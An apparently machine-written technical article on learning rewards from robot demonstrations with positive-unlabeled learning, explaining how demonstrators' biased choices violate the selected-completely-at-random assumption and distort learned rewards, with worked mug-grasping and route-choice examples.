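# Demonstrations as a biased sample of acceptable behavior: the selected-completely-at-random assumption and learned rewards

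## Learning a reward from demonstrations and unlabeled behavior

A reward model scores an AI system's behavior, and the system is trained to raise that score. Engineers often build reward models from demonstrations, which are recordings of an expert doing the task that they take to be acceptable. They know far less about the system's own attempts, some of which fail. Positive-unlabeled learning, the standard mathematics for such data, usually assumes that the known good examples are a random sample of all good examples, but demonstrators seldom choose at random. Someone who teaches a robot arm to put a mug on a shelf shows one or two of the many grips that would work, and a reward model built on those recordings may score the other grips as failures.

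### Policies, rewards and demonstrations

The robot arm has a camera and a gripper. Many times a second, a control program called the policy takes in the state, which consists of the camera image and the joint positions, and outputs the next movement. The robot that runs the policy is called the agent. In reinforcement learning, the policy improves by trial and error. The arm attempts the task, each moment of the attempt receives a numerical score called the reward, and a training algorithm changes the policy so that movements that led to a high total reward become more frequent. A rollout is the recording of one attempt by the agent. A demonstration is the same kind of recording with an expert in control, such as a person steering the arm remotely.

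Writing a reward by hand is awkward even for a task like putting a mug on a shelf. A reward given only when the mug is on the shelf provides no feedback until the robot arm succeeds by luck. A reward for bringing the gripper close to the mug favors hovering beside it without ever picking it up. *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues, 2021) gives the usual argument for demonstrations, which is that a correct reward is tedious or impossible to design for many real applications, while showing correct behavior is often easy and cheap.

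People could instead score a sample of attempts, and a model could learn to predict the scores. But scoring takes a lot of human effort, so the sample covers only a fraction of what the agent might do, and the policy tends to settle on behavior that the model overrates. Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, saw this in a simulated lifting task. Their baseline model kept predicting high reward after the arm had dropped the object, because the gripper had moved out of the camera's view.

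Behavioral cloning, the most direct use of demonstrations, fits the policy to the expert's movements state by state, without learning a reward. Ho and Ermon (2016) explain in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* that its errors compound. A small slip takes the arm into a state that the demonstrations do not cover, where the next slip is more likely and larger. Learning a reward from the demonstrations reduces this problem, because the reward scores whole attempts and the agent can use it to practice.

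### Adversarial imitation

Ho and Ermon's own method, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), is the best-known way to get such a reward. It trains two networks against each other. One is the policy. The other is the discriminator, a classifier that receives samples x from the demonstrations and from the rollouts and outputs D(x), its estimate of the probability that x came from the expert. Training pushes the discriminator to maximize

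E_expert[log D(x)] + E_agent[log(1 − D(x))],

where each E is an average over the data named beside it. The agent's reward is −log(1 − D(x)). A state with D = 0.1 earns about 0.1, one with D = 0.5 about 0.7, one with D = 0.9 about 2.3. The policy therefore shifts toward states that the discriminator classes as the expert's, the agent produces new rollouts, the discriminator trains on those, and the cycle repeats until the two sets of data look alike and D sits near one half everywhere. (Ho and Ermon defined D the other way round, as high for the agent; the formulas above follow the convention of Orsini and colleagues.)

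In tests on nine simulated control tasks, Ho and Ermon's method almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance on the harder ones, whatever the number of demonstrations. It matched the expert on a simulated humanoid, where behavioral cloning never got past 60%. Cloning did better on one simple reaching task. Ten years later, *TAD* (2026), a method for training one robot policy on the recorded runs of another, and *Adversarial Dual On-Policy Distillation from Expressive Teacher* (2026) still take their rewards from a discriminator.

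### Acceptable, demonstrated, unlabeled

GAIL sorts behavior by who produced it. To ask whether behavior is any good, one needs a second variable.

Let x be a piece of behavior, which can be a state, a trajectory (the sequence of states and actions in one attempt) or a language model's written answer. Let y = 1 if x is acceptable, meaning that the designer would be content with it whether or not anyone demonstrated it, and y = 0 otherwise. Let s = 1 if x is a demonstration and s = 0 otherwise. The variable s comes from *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Elkan and Noto, 2008), where it records whether an example is labeled.

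Only acceptable behavior can have s = 1, so Pr(s = 1 | x, y = 0) = 0. This is an assumption about the demonstrator, and real data can violate it. Orsini and colleagues worked with human recordings of a simulated hand hammering a nail and suspected, from the low scores, that some showed failures. Where the assumption holds, s = 1 implies y = 1, but an attempt with s = 0 may be either a fumble or a good grip that the demonstrator did not happen to use.

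A classifier for y would ordinarily need examples of both classes. Positive-unlabeled (PU) learning trains one from known positives and examples whose class is unknown. Such data are common. *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, a survey by Bekker and Davis (2020), gives the example of medical records, which list the diseases that doctors have diagnosed but not the ones a patient lacks, so a missing diagnosis doesn't show that the patient is free of the disease. In Elkan and Noto's protein data, the positives were 2,453 records from a specialized database of proteins involved in signaling across cell membranes, and the unlabeled set was 4,906 records drawn at random from the rest of a general protein database. A manual check of the unlabeled set found 348 proteins, about 7%, that belonged in the specialized database.

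GAIL trains its discriminator as though every rollout were a negative example. This is nearly true early in training, when the arm mostly fails, but it becomes false as the policy improves and more rollouts put the mug on the shelf. Xu and Denil applied positive-unlabeled learning to imitation, keeping the demonstrations as positives and treating the rollouts as an unlabeled mixture of successes and failures.

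### One pool or two collections

PU data can come from a single pool that someone has partly labeled, as when engineers record a thousand runs of the arm and a supervisor marks some of the good ones. The positives and the unlabeled examples can also come from separate collections, as with Elkan and Noto's proteins. Bekker and Davis call these the single-training-set and case-control scenarios. *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses the shorter names one-sample and two-sample. Imitation is normally a two-sample problem, because a person records the demonstrations once and the agent then produces rollouts for as long as training lasts.

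The class prior, the share of positives in the unlabeled data, depends on how the unlabeled runs were collected. Suppose a fraction π of all runs is acceptable. If the unlabeled runs are a separate random sample, the class prior is π. If they are what remains of a single pool after the supervisor removes the runs she ticked, the class prior falls to (1 − c)π / (1 − cπ), where c is the fraction of acceptable runs she ticks. When half the runs are acceptable and she ticks half of those, the class prior of the remainder is one third. The lack of a tick is therefore mild evidence against a run in a single pool, but not in separate collections. Wang and colleagues found that two-sample methods lost a good deal of performance on one-sample data until they were corrected for this shift in the class prior.

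Unlike in the textbook settings, the class prior in imitation rises as the agent improves, because the unlabeled data come from its current policy. Xu and Denil noted this but held the prior fixed during training, choosing its value by trying several. On the lifting task, 0.5 worked best. The discriminator classed every trajectory as a failure when the value was low and as a success when it was high.

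### How an acceptable behavior comes to be demonstrated

Nothing so far fixes *which* acceptable behaviors receive a label. Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018), in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, describe the selection by a propensity score, a term they took from causal inference:

e(x) = Pr(s = 1 | y = 1, x).

This is the chance that an acceptable behavior with features x ends up as a demonstration. Its average over all acceptable behavior is c, the fraction that gets a label. The survey by Bekker and Davis gives the consequence for the data. If f₊(x) is the distribution of acceptable behavior and f_l(x) the distribution of the demonstrations, then

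f_l(x) = (e(x) / c) · f₊(x).

Suppose a supervisor has 100 acceptable mug placements, 50 that grip the handle and 50 that grip the rim, and keeps 20 of the handle grips and 5 of the rim grips as demonstrations. Then e, the fraction kept for each grip, is 0.4 for the handle and 0.1 for the rim, and c, the fraction kept overall, is 0.25. Handle grips make up 50% of acceptable behavior but 50% × 0.4/0.25 = 80% of the demonstrations. When demonstrations and unlabeled behavior are collected separately, nobody picks demonstrations from a pool, but e(x)/c is still the factor by which the demonstrator over- or under-represents x.

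Most PU methods assume that this factor is 1 everywhere. Examples are *selected completely at random* (SCAR) when e(x) = c for every positive x, so the features of an acceptable behavior don't affect its chance of being labeled. For example, a supervisor would satisfy this assumption if she rolled a die for each good run and kept the run only on a six, making e(x) = 1/6 throughout. Her demonstrations would have, on average, the same proportion of rim grips as acceptable behavior overall. Earlier papers had relied on the assumption, sometimes without stating it, before Elkan and Noto stated it formally.

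Under the weaker *selected at random* (SAR) assumption, e(x) may vary, but only with the observed features of x. The supervisor who prefers the handle fits this assumption as long as the camera shows which grip the arm used. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (Bekker and Davis, 2018), a workshop paper, proposed the assumption, and Bekker and colleagues set it out at length. They give a medical example in which a sick person's record contains the diagnosis only if she saw a doctor, which depends on the severity of her symptoms and her socioeconomic status. Despite its name, SAR allows selection to be heavily biased. But because the bias is a function of recorded features, someone who knew the function could correct for it, for example by giving rarely shown behavior more weight. Weighting cannot recover acceptable behavior with e(x) = 0, because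 the demonstrator would never show it and there would be no demonstration to weight.

Bekker and colleagues call every other case *selected not at random*. They describe it as selection that depends on how likely x is to be positive, even given the features. Their example is a moderately interesting web page that a reader likes on some days and ignores on others. In robotics, a likelier source is something the demonstrator perceives but the recording omits. Suppose she feels through the controls that a mug is full, so she avoids gripping it by the rim. If full and empty mugs look the same in the camera image, the features in x don't explain her choice. Averaging over full and empty mugs still gives a value for e(x), but that value holds only while the proportion of full mugs stays the same.

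### Behaving like the expert and behaving acceptably

Whether any of this is a problem depends on what the designer wants, and the literature on imitation runs two aims together.

One aim is to behave like the expert, which GAIL pursues by distribution matching. Ho and Ermon proved that their objective drives the policy toward visiting each state and taking each action as often as the expert does. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) notes that the reward GAIL learns may not be a true reward for the task, though it works for matching. In the mug example, the target for this aim is f_l itself, 80% handle and 20% rim. An agent that used the rim half the time would imitate the expert poorly, so a lower reward for its extra rim grips would be correct. The expert's preferences are not a bias here because they are what the agent is meant to learn. Too few demonstrations can still hurt, since by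 chance they miss some things the expert does.

The other aim is to behave acceptably, which Xu and Denil argue is what people usually want from imitation. They want an agent that completes the task, and the demonstrations are examples of success. The target is then the whole region where y = 1, regardless of the proportions within it, and a demonstrator's habits become a source of error. A reward that scores the rim grip lower is wrong, because the designer would have accepted that grip. *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) draws the same distinction in discriminator training, which raises the reward for the expert's episodes and lowers it for the agent's, successful or not. It calls the successful agent episodes in the negative class *false negatives*.

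Conversely, an agent can earn reward for resembling the expert while doing the task badly. In *KlaskTron-IL* (2026), a benchmark in which a simulated player pushes a ball around a table, a GAIL discriminator gave higher scores the closer the player was to the ball. The expert does tend to stay near the ball, but the trained agent still played poorly. *KlaskTron-IL* does not attribute this to GAIL itself, since the discriminator may have told expert from agent simply by the size of their movements. Still, the scores show that a learned reward can favor one trait of good play without favoring good play overall.

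Matching the demonstrator has some merit as a cautious choice. A demonstrator who never swings a full mug over a laptop has good reason not to, and an agent that matches her will not do it either. How strictly the agent must match depends on the reward formula. Orsini and colleagues note that GAIL's reward puts a finite penalty on visiting a state that the expert never visits, while a popular variant, log D − log(1 − D), makes the penalty infinite if the discriminator is perfect. Both formulas penalize a swing over the laptop and a perfectly good grip that she never uses, such as one around the body of the mug, in the same way, because both behaviors are missing from the demonstrations. Bekker and colleagues observe that if any behavior can have any propensity score, we cannot tell from the data whether an example lacks a label because it is probably negative or because its kind seldom gets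 one. Elkan and Noto concluded that learning y is impossible without some assumption about which positives receive labels.

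## Where the random-selection assumption enters the mathematics

Under SCAR, learning y from positive and unlabeled data is nearly as easy as ordinary classification. Two short derivations show why. The first converts the chance that a run is labeled into the chance that it is acceptable, and the second computes a training loss for negatives without any labeled negatives. Most steps in both hold for any demonstrator.

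### From the chance of a label to the chance of being acceptable

Take a single pool of recorded runs in which a supervisor has ticked some of the good ones. A classifier trained to separate ticked from unticked runs estimates g(x) = P(s = 1 | x), the chance that a run with features x has a tick. The designer wants P(y = 1 | x) instead. Because the supervisor ticks only acceptable runs, a run gets a tick only if it is acceptable and she then picks it. The chance that it is acceptable is P(y = 1 | x), and the chance that she picks it, given that it is acceptable, is the propensity score e(x). Multiplying the two gives

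g(x) = e(x) · P(y = 1 | x).

Nothing here restricts how the supervisor chooses among the good runs, and *AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-unlabeled Data with Confidence* (2026) proves the identity in this general form. SCAR enters at the next step. If e(x) equals the same constant c for every x, then

P(y = 1 | x) = P(s = 1 | x) / c.

Elkan and Noto's central result applies when the labeled positives are chosen at random. An engineer can train an ordinary classifier to predict whether an example is labeled, then divide its output by a constant c, the fraction of positives that are labeled, to get the probability that the example is positive. Elkan and Noto remark that the proof is simple but that nobody had published it. They tested the method on 500 positive and 1,000 negative points, with 20% of the positives labeled, and estimated c as 0.193 from 20 labeled validation points. Where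 the data were dense, the corrected classifier agreed closely with one trained on all the true classes.

Some uses don't even need c. Dividing by a constant leaves the order of the scores unchanged, so g ranks runs correctly by their chance of being acceptable. For a yes-or-no decision, the cutoff moves from 0.5 to 0.5c. Elkan and Noto also give a way to retrain with weights. Each unlabeled run enters the training set twice, once as a positive with weight

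w(x) = ((1 − c) / c) · (g(x) / (1 − g(x)))

and once as a negative with weight 1 − w(x). If c = 0.2 and g(x) = 0.1, an unlabeled run counts as 44% positive.

When e(x) varies, dividing by c no longer recovers the probability that a behavior is acceptable, and the classifier can even rank behaviors in the wrong order. The supervisor from the mug example keeps 40% of the acceptable handle grips and 10% of the acceptable rim grips. Suppose that every firm rim grip is acceptable, while a loose handle grip drops the mug half the time. The rim grip gets g = 0.1 and the loose handle grip gets g = 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so the classifier ranks the loose handle grip higher.

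### The loss on negatives that nobody labeled

Neural networks learn by lowering an average loss, and here the missing negatives are an obstacle. Write ℓ₁(x) for the loss that a classifier incurs on x when the right answer is "acceptable" and ℓ₀(x) for its loss when the right answer is "unacceptable". With D(x) as the classifier's output, the usual choices are −log D(x) and −log(1 − D(x)). If π is the class prior, the quantity to minimize is

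π · E₊[ℓ₁] + (1 − π) · E₋[ℓ₀],

where E₊ and E₋ are averages over acceptable and unacceptable rollouts. Nobody has a sample for E₋. But the rollouts as a whole are a mixture, f = π f₊ + (1 − π) f₋, so the average of ℓ₀ over all rollouts is π E₊[ℓ₀] + (1 − π) E₋[ℓ₀]. Rearranging gives

(1 − π) · E₋[ℓ₀] = E_rollouts[ℓ₀] − π · E₊[ℓ₀].

In words, the loss on the unseen negatives equals the loss on the unlabeled data minus the class prior times the loss on the positives, with all of them scored as if they were negatives. Substituting this into the total gives the PU risk:

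π · E₊[ℓ₁] + E_rollouts[ℓ₀] − π · E₊[ℓ₀].

The steps so far use only the definition of a mixture. SCAR enters when we compute E₊ by averaging over the demonstrations, which is valid only if the demonstrations follow f₊. If they follow a skewed f_l, the subtraction removes too much loss for behavior the demonstrator favors and too little for other acceptable behavior. The loss that should have been removed is then counted as if it came from negatives.

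*Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator* (Kiryo, Niu and colleagues, 2017) defines f₊ as the positive part of the same distribution that supplies the unlabeled data. When the unlabeled data are rollouts, f₊ is the mix of acceptable behavior that the agent currently produces, so SCAR requires the demonstrations to be drawn from that mix. Even a demonstrator who chose between two good grips by tossing a coin would violate SCAR if the agent used one of them in nine out of ten of its own successes. The agent's mix also shifts during training.

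With neural networks, engineers usually set the difference E_rollouts[ℓ₀] − π E₊[ℓ₀] to zero whenever its estimate is negative. A true loss cannot be negative, and without this floor a flexible network can lower its training loss without limit by memorizing the positives. The floor reduces overfitting but doesn't correct selection bias, because it depends only on the sign of the estimate and doesn't change the mix of behaviors among the positives.

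Kiryo and colleagues tested the floor on a classifier that separates even from odd handwritten digits, trained on 100 labeled positives and 59,900 unlabeled images. Without the floor, the training loss fell below zero, and the loss on new images ended up higher than that of a classifier trained on just 100 positives and 50 negatives. With the floor, the loss on new images was the lowest of the three. Xu and Denil use the floored risk for their imitation rewards.

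### Why the data leave the class prior open

Both derivations need either c or π, and the data supply neither directly. In a single pool, c equals the labeled share of runs divided by π, so either value gives the other. With separate collections, that share has no meaning because it only reflects how many demonstrations somebody chose to record.

Suppose a mobile robot has to cross a room with a table in the middle. It can pass the table on the left (route A) or on the right (route B), and the designer accepts either. It can also hit the table (C). Of its rollouts, 30% take route A, 30% take route B and 40% hit the table. The demonstrations are half A and half B.

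A class prior of 0.6 explains these data if every A and B run is acceptable and every collision is not. A prior of 0.3 explains them equally well if only half of the A runs and half of the B runs are acceptable and the rest have some fault that the camera doesn't record, such as a scratched floor. In both cases, the rollouts divide 30/30/40 and the demonstrations divide 50/50. *Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility* (Zhu, Fjeldsted et al., 2023) gives the general proof, which moves any part of the positives to the negative side without changing the mixture. Every prior from 0 to 0.6 therefore fits, but no higher prior does. A prior of 0.7, for example, would require 35% of the rollouts to take route A, but only 30% do.

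The usual solution is to choose the largest prior that fits the data, which is the smallest value of f(x) / f_l(x) over all x that appear in the demonstrations. Subtracting the positives' share from the rollouts then leaves a density that reaches zero but is never negative. This estimate equals the true prior under the irreducibility assumption, that the unacceptable behavior is not itself a mixture containing the distribution of acceptable behavior. Irreducibility holds if some kind of acceptable behavior never looks like a failure. Bekker and colleagues observe that the various assumptions used to identify the prior all attribute as many missing labels as possible to infrequent labeling instead of a shortage of positives.

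Zhu and colleagues show that irreducibility often fails. For example, when a shop predicts purchases from demographic data, no customer profile guarantees a purchase, so every kind of buyer also appears among the people who do not buy. When irreducibility fails, the estimate is too high. In the robot's case, if half of all crossings scratched the floor invisibly, the estimate would be 0.6 when the truth was 0.3.

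Elkan and Noto's estimate of c also depends on such an assumption. They average g(x) over labeled examples, which gives c only if P(y = 1 | x) = 1 for each of them, meaning that no unacceptable run shares their features. They cite a proof that the share of positives cannot be identified when the labeled and unlabeled examples are collected separately. Later methods estimate it by adding an assumption about the negatives.

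### Two safe routes and a collision

In the robot example, the demonstrations are not a random draw from the acceptable runs. Suppose again that every A run and every B run is acceptable, so the true prior π is 0.6. Under SCAR, the estimated chance that a rollout of a given kind is acceptable is π times that kind's share of the demonstrations, divided by its share of the rollouts. For a discriminator D trained to its optimum on equal amounts of demonstration and rollout data, this estimate is π · D(x) / (1 − D(x)).

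When demonstrations are split evenly between routes A and B, the formula works. Each route gets 0.6 × 0.5 / 0.3 = 1, and collisions get 0. If the demonstrator instead takes route A nine times in ten, perhaps because it is nearer to her, route A gets 0.6 × 0.9 / 0.3 = 1.8, which is impossible for a probability, and route B gets 0.6 × 0.1 / 0.3 = 0.2.

An engineer who saw 1.8 would conclude that something was wrong with the inputs and would naturally suspect the prior. The usual estimate of the prior is the largest value that leaves no negative density, and using it removes the impossible number. The ratio of rollout share to demonstration share is 0.3 / 0.9 = 1/3 for route A and 0.3 / 0.1 = 3 for route B, so the estimated prior is 1/3. Route A then gets exactly 1, and route B drops to 0.11.

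| Behavior | Share of rollouts | Demonstrations 50/50, prior 0.6 | Demonstrations 90/10, prior 0.6 | Demonstrations 90/10, estimated prior 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route A (acceptable) | 30% | 1 | 1.8 | 1 |
| Route B (acceptable) | 30% | 1 | 0.2 | 0.11 |
| Collision C | 40% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every number in the last column is a valid probability and nothing in the output shows a mistake, yet route B counts as unacceptable because it is mostly missing from the demonstrations. Its score of 0.11 is the demonstrator's propensity for B divided by her propensity for A (1/9), so it measures her habits, not the quality of the route. Recording ten thousand demonstrations instead of ten would only make the 0.11 more precise. Weighting each B demonstration more heavily would restore both scores to 1, but only if someone knew how strongly she prefers A.

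The data cannot reveal the error because they fit another case equally well. In that case, the demonstrator picks at random from all acceptable runs, the true prior is 1/3, and eight out of nine B runs are unacceptable for some reason that the recordings don't show. Acceptable behavior is then 90% A and 10% B, the same as in the demonstrations. A learner with only demonstrations and rollouts cannot tell the two cases apart, though a designer who knows the room can.

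At a prior of 1/3, the floor on the PU risk makes no difference, because subtracting a third of the demonstration density from the rollouts leaves 0 on A, 0.27 on B and 0.40 on C, none of which is negative. At the true prior of 0.6, the remainder is −0.24 on A, +0.24 on B and +0.40 on C, so the floor does operate. The classifier with the lowest floored loss then accepts route B, because the floor removes any gain from rejecting it while the few B demonstrations still penalize rejection. This result requires both a good value for the prior and at least some demonstrations of B. If she never shows B, accepting B and rejecting it both bring the floored loss to zero, as does accepting some of the collisions. Xu and Denil point out more generally that the PU objective pushes some proportion of the unlabeled data toward the positive class, and that the classifier's inductive bias (its built-in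 tendency to generalize one way rather than another) determines which examples are pushed.

Biased labels also reduce accuracy in experiments. *PUe* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares the floored risk with a version that weights the positives to undo the bias. The weighting raised accuracy from 87.8% to 92.5% on handwritten digits, from 82.5% to 83.3% on small photographs, and from 69.2% to 69.4% on data from an Alzheimer's imaging study. The last two gains are within the spread between runs. The paper also proves an error bound for the ordinary estimator under biased labels. One of the bound's two terms shrinks as the data grow, but the other, 2π L_max n_U / (n_U + n_P), does not if the unlabeled and positive sets grow in proportion. Here L_max is the largest possible loss, and n_U and n_P are the numbers of unlabeled and positive examples. The bound is only an upper limit on the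 error, so this term alone doesn't prove that an error persists, though one does in the robot example.

### How many examples the theory requires

Most guarantees for PU learning assume that the class prior is known. Mansouri and Ben-David (2025), in *Learning from positive and unlabeled examples*, worked out how many examples a learner needs when the prior is unknown, both for positives drawn at random and for several kinds of non-random selection.

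In the most favorable case, there is no noise, so each x is either always or never acceptable, and some classifier in the family under consideration makes no mistakes. Let ε be the error rate the designer will tolerate, and let d be the family's VC dimension, a standard measure of flexibility equal to the largest number of points that its classifiers can label in every possible combination. With random positives, about d/ε positives and d/ε unlabeled examples are enough, up to logarithmic factors. The learning rule that achieves this considers only the classifiers that accept every demonstration and chooses the one that accepts the fewest rollouts. This result dates to 2002, and Mansouri and Ben-David proved a nearly matching lower bound on the number of positives.

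When the positives are a biased draw from acceptable behavior, the same rule still works but needs about d/(rε) positives. The requirement for unlabeled examples doesn't change. The weight ratio r is the smallest ratio, over the relevant sets of behavior, of a set's probability among the demonstrations to its probability among all acceptable behavior. For the robot, r is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, so the guarantee requires five times as many demonstrations. If the demonstrator never takes route B, r is zero and no number of demonstrations is enough. Mansouri and Ben-David give the extreme case of a demonstrator who repeats a single behavior forever, so the learner has only one labeled example and the problem is unsolvable.

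The fivefold penalty is mild compared with the score of 0.11 because the learning rules differ. A rule that must accept every demonstration accepts route B once a single B demonstration appears, however rare such demonstrations are. Among 20 demonstrations, the chance of having none of B is about 12% with the 90/10 split and about one in a million with an even split. This result depends on the noise-free assumption, which excludes the second world, where only one B run in nine is acceptable. The assumption is fragile, since a single recorded failure among the demonstrations would force the rule to accept that failure. Discriminators trained on average losses do not have to accept every demonstration, so the frequency of B matters for them.

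Demonstrations can also contain situations that the rollouts never reach, for example when the expert gets to parts of a task that the agent has not yet reached. Mansouri and Ben-David call this positive covariate shift. They prove that no weight ratio above zero is enough by itself in this case, and that the number of examples must grow with the size of the space of possible inputs. Learning becomes possible again if acceptable and unacceptable behavior are assumed to lie a certain distance apart, but the number of unlabeled examples in their guarantee grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions. Camera images have thousands of dimensions, so the guarantee has no practical use for them.

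If no classifier in the family is perfect, the requirement rises to about d/ε² examples of each kind, even with random positives and a known prior. Cutting the tolerated excess error tenfold then takes a hundred times the data. If the prior is unknown, no amount of data is enough to approach the best classifier. A learner can guarantee only an error of about max(π, 1 − π) / min(π, 1 − π) times the best achievable one, which is 1.5 times at a prior of 0.6 and nine times at 0.9. The proof uses a simple case of the identifiability problem, in which all the data consist of one behavior x that is acceptable either 90% of the time or 10% of the time. The positives and the unlabeled examples look the same in both cases, so whichever label the learner gives x, it is wrong 90% of the time in one of them.

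Mansouri and Ben-David's last guarantee allows the demonstrations to come from any distribution. Its bound adds to the usual error a term proportional to the distance between the distribution of demonstrations and the distribution of acceptable behavior, and more data do not reduce this term. In the robot example, the term is 1.92 even when the prior is known, so the bound gives no information, because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

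An engineer could instead make the assumption true by drawing rollouts at random, having a person check each one, and keeping the acceptable ones as the positives. *Active learning from positive and unlabeled examples* (2026) notes that each positive found this way takes 1/π checks on average, where π is the proportion of rollouts that are acceptable. That is fewer than two checks when π is 0.6, but a hundred for an agent that succeeds once in a hundred attempts.

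## How demonstrators select the behavior they show

Engineers usually collect demonstrations by asking someone to do the task and recording it, rather than by drawing rollouts at random and checking each one. The demonstrator's choices therefore set the propensity score e(x). Those choices have several causes, and how much each one distorts the learned reward depends on whether it acts only through recorded features (SAR), acts through something unrecorded, or leaves some acceptable behavior with a propensity of zero.

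### Personal style

People who steer the same robot through the same task move it differently. In a test of *TRIP-Bag* (2026), a portable remote-control system, participants split an egg with two robot arms. The robot arms met in a different zone for each participant, although the room and task settings were the same. *Eliciting Compatible Demonstrations for Multi-Human Imitation Learning* (Gandhi, Karamcheti and colleagues, 2022) describes two people putting a nut on a peg. One moves the arm across the table and then down to the nut, while the other moves down and then across. Both ways work, and neither person is likely to notice making a choice.

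A trajectory shows which way the arm went, so a preference of this kind usually satisfies SAR. With a single demonstrator, though, the style that person doesn't use may have a propensity of zero. With several, the propensity depends on who collected the data. If three people record 50 runs each and only one of them moves the arm down first, a third of the demonstrations go down first, whatever the share of such runs among all acceptable ones. If that person is replaced by someone who doesn't move the arm down first, none of the demonstrations do.

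Resemblance to one expert is therefore a poor measure of quality. Kuhar, Cheng and colleagues (2023) make this argument in *Learning to Discern* about methods that judge new demonstrations by how well they match an expert's policy. Equally skilled people can do a task in very different ways, so a poor match may reflect a different style rather than less skill. A GAIL discriminator also scores behavior by its resemblance to the expert's.

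Operators also differ in when they step in. In *I3L* (2026), a method that improves a policy over rounds of human correction, three people with varying experience each supervised 25 episodes per round of a robot learning to hang a mug. In the first round, one operator's interventions made up 34.6% of the data and the other two operators' about 16%. After three rounds, the cumulative shares were 19.9%, 11.8% and 14.7%. The selection depends partly on how bad an attempt must look before a person takes over, which is not recorded. Three people are too few to tell whether experience or temperament made the difference.

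### One choice among equally good actions

Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, give the example of a car at a crossroad that can turn left or right. An imitation learner sees only the turn the expert took, not how close the expert came to taking the other one. If the expert always turns right, the left turn has zero propensity, even if the expert considers both turns equally good.

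Programs that act as experts often show little variety in their behavior. Jia, Blessing and colleagues (2024) note in *Towards Diverse Behaviors* that the demonstrations in two large simulated benchmarks were generated by motion planning and lack diversity. Their own benchmark, D3IL, consists of simulated robot tasks for which they listed the distinct ways to succeed. In one task, the arm can take 24 routes to a finish line without touching any of six obstacles.

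Jia and colleagues measure variety by the behavior entropy, −Σ p_i log_n p_i, where n is the number of ways to do the task and p_i is the share of runs that use way i. It equals 0 when every run uses the same way and 1 when all ways are equally common. For the mobile robot that passes a table on the left or the right, an even split gives 1 and a 90/10 split gives 0.47. An expert can have high entropy and still be rigid. A demonstrator who goes left whenever the robot starts on the left and right whenever it starts on the right has an entropy near 1, yet the other route has zero propensity from any given start. Jia and colleagues therefore also compute the entropy separately for each starting state and average the results.

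The D3IL obstacle data contain four demonstrations of each route, 96 in all. The balance is deliberate, so the data don't show which routes people would have chosen by themselves. *Offline Learning of Controllable Diverse Behaviors* (2025) builds unbalanced versions of the D3IL data because the originals were too even to test whether a method reproduces a skewed mix.

Even balanced demonstrations can produce a narrow policy. Jia and colleagues trained a transformer to output one fixed action for each sequence of recent states. On the obstacle task it succeeded 83% of the time with an entropy of 0. A diffusion model, which builds each action from random noise and can therefore act differently in the same state, succeeded 95% of the time with an entropy of 0.86. If an engineer used the transformer as the expert for another robot, all the demonstrations would follow one route and the other 23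 routes would have zero propensity.

### Starting states and equipment

Demonstrations cover only the situations that the collectors set up. If every recording starts with the mug on the left half of the table, a grip that works only on the right half has zero propensity. This matters only if the agent's rollouts sometimes start with the mug on the right, and it is one of the easier gaps to close. For a D3IL task in which the arm pushes a box into place, Jia and colleagues drew the starting positions uniformly at random and collected 500 demonstrations of pushing from inside the box and 500 from outside. *Multi-Camera View Scaling for Data-Efficient Robot Imitation Learning* (2026) cites earlier work in which the variety of environments mattered far more for generalization than the number of demonstrations.

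Equipment has subtler effects. In the *TRIP-Bag* tests, the place where one user's two arms met shifted from one location to another. The developers attribute this largely to the height and placement of the system, which changed the operator's posture. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (2026) measures how the control interface, its delay and the mapping from the operator's movements to the robot's affect the pace of recording and the continuity of the demonstrations. SAR can still hold if the recording includes such variables. If it omits them, two laboratories with different tables may find different propensities for the same grip, with no way to explain the difference from the data.

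The display the operator watches can have the same effect. *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns* (2026), a study of people controlling a robot hand, starts from the observation that operators act on the cues they are shown, which the policy may not receive. For example, the robot's hand might hide the mug's handle on the operator's screen, so she grasps the rim. If the policy's camera shows the handle clearly, nothing in its images explains her choice. This is selection not at random, and collecting more runs with the same screen would not reveal it.

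### Easy and clearly correct cases

A demonstrator who wants to set a good example tends to avoid borderline cases. Bekker and Davis describe a formal version of this pattern, the probabilistic gap assumption, in which the propensity score rises with the probability that x is acceptable minus the probability that it is not, or 2P(y = 1 | x) − 1. Their examples are that diseases with few symptoms are harder to diagnose and that people click more often on advertisements that interest them more. They did not measure robot operators.

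This is a special case of SAR because the propensity depends on x alone. It is fairly benign because the propensity rises with the probability of being acceptable, so their product g(x), the chance of a label, rises too. A classifier that separates labeled from unlabeled behavior therefore still ranks behaviors correctly. Suppose a centered grip on a mug always works and the demonstrator shows 40% of those runs, while a grip near the edge works 70% of the time and she shows 10% of its successful runs. The values of g are 0.40 and 0.07. The order is right, but the edge grip appears only 18% as likely to be acceptable as the centered one, when the true figure is 70%.

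The assumption accounts for demonstrators' caution but not their habits. It requires two behaviors that are equally certain to be acceptable to have the same propensity, so it fails when a demonstrator prefers one of two equally safe routes. It also allows a propensity of zero for doubtful cases. For example, if a demonstrator never shows an edge grip, the learner has no evidence that any edge grip succeeds.

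### Keeping only clean runs

Collectors select again when they decide which recordings to keep. Discarding failures is harmless in itself, since it helps ensure that every demonstration is acceptable. The six-operator datasets in robomimic, a widely used robot benchmark, contain only successful runs, and *Freeze, Don't Clone* (2026) notes that these runs still include indirect paths and different strategies.

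Discarding untidy successes introduces bias, but it can improve the trained policy. Kuhar and colleagues trained a scoring model on demonstrations labeled good, okay or bad, then used it to pick 50 of 150 demonstrations from operators not in its training data. The model's pick contained 39 good demonstrations, and a random pick contained 18. Policies trained on the random pick succeeded 20% of the time, compared with 44% for the model's pick and 46% for a perfect pick. On a real block-stacking robot, the same filtering raised success from 50% to 80%, though over only ten trials.

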